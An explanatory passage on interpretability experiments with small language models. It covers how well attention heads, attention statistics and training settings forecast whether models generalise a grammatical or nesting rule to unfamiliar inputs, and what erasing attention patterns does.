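The second experiment used 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that differed essentially only in their random seeds. All of them turned statements into questions perfectly when the sentences were like those in training. They were also tested on unfamiliar sentences, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A model that has learned the grammar moves "does" to the front, while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb moves "doesn't".

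Of the 59 models with a head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule. That 76% made up 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule, so about 53 of the 79 models (67%) did so overall. Finding the head raised the probability that a model mostly followed the rule only from 67% to 76%, a much weaker result than the one for parentheses.

As a stricter test on the parentheses models, the experimenters fitted each forecasting method on some models and tried it on others. The table shows how often each method ranked a model from the nesting group above one from outside it. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

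| Basis for the forecast | Models with familiar training settings | Models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| The attention head described above | 85% | 73% |
| General statistics of attention | 88% | 75% |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 95% | 54% |

Knowing a model's training settings was more useful than inspecting its internals when similar models were available for comparison. For a new combination of layers and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but inspection still helped. Inspection may therefore be most valuable for a new kind of model, although a ranking that is wrong a quarter of the time is a weak basis for a high-stakes decision.

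Some heads also did not cause the behaviour they predicted. The experimenters erased the patterns by making every head give equal weight to all earlier symbols. In models with one type of head, this made nesting behaviour less common on the unfamiliar strings, as expected if the head helped to apply the rule. In models with another type, it made nesting behaviour more common, so that type predicted the nesting rule even though it worked against it. In the question models, erasing the pattern changed almost nothing.

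A developer who tested the patterns' causal role only on familiar strings would have learned little about their effect on unfamiliar ones. Erasing the patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. The networks may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar data better than other features did, so it isn't settled which kind of internal evidence is more reliable.

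Running the models on the unfamiliar strings, rather than inspecting them, revealed which ones judged strings by their first symbol. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* likewise considers such failures on unfamiliar data a significant challenge for current inspection methods. Larger models are even harder to inspect, because any single head matters less and researchers seldom know in advance which rules a model might have learned.

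The forecasts also depended on cases with known outcomes. To measure how reliably a head indicated the nesting rule, the experimenters had to run many models on the very strings whose results they wanted to forecast. Developers can't do this for a question that nobody can check. They would have to calibrate the sign on other questions and assume it is equally reliable on this one.
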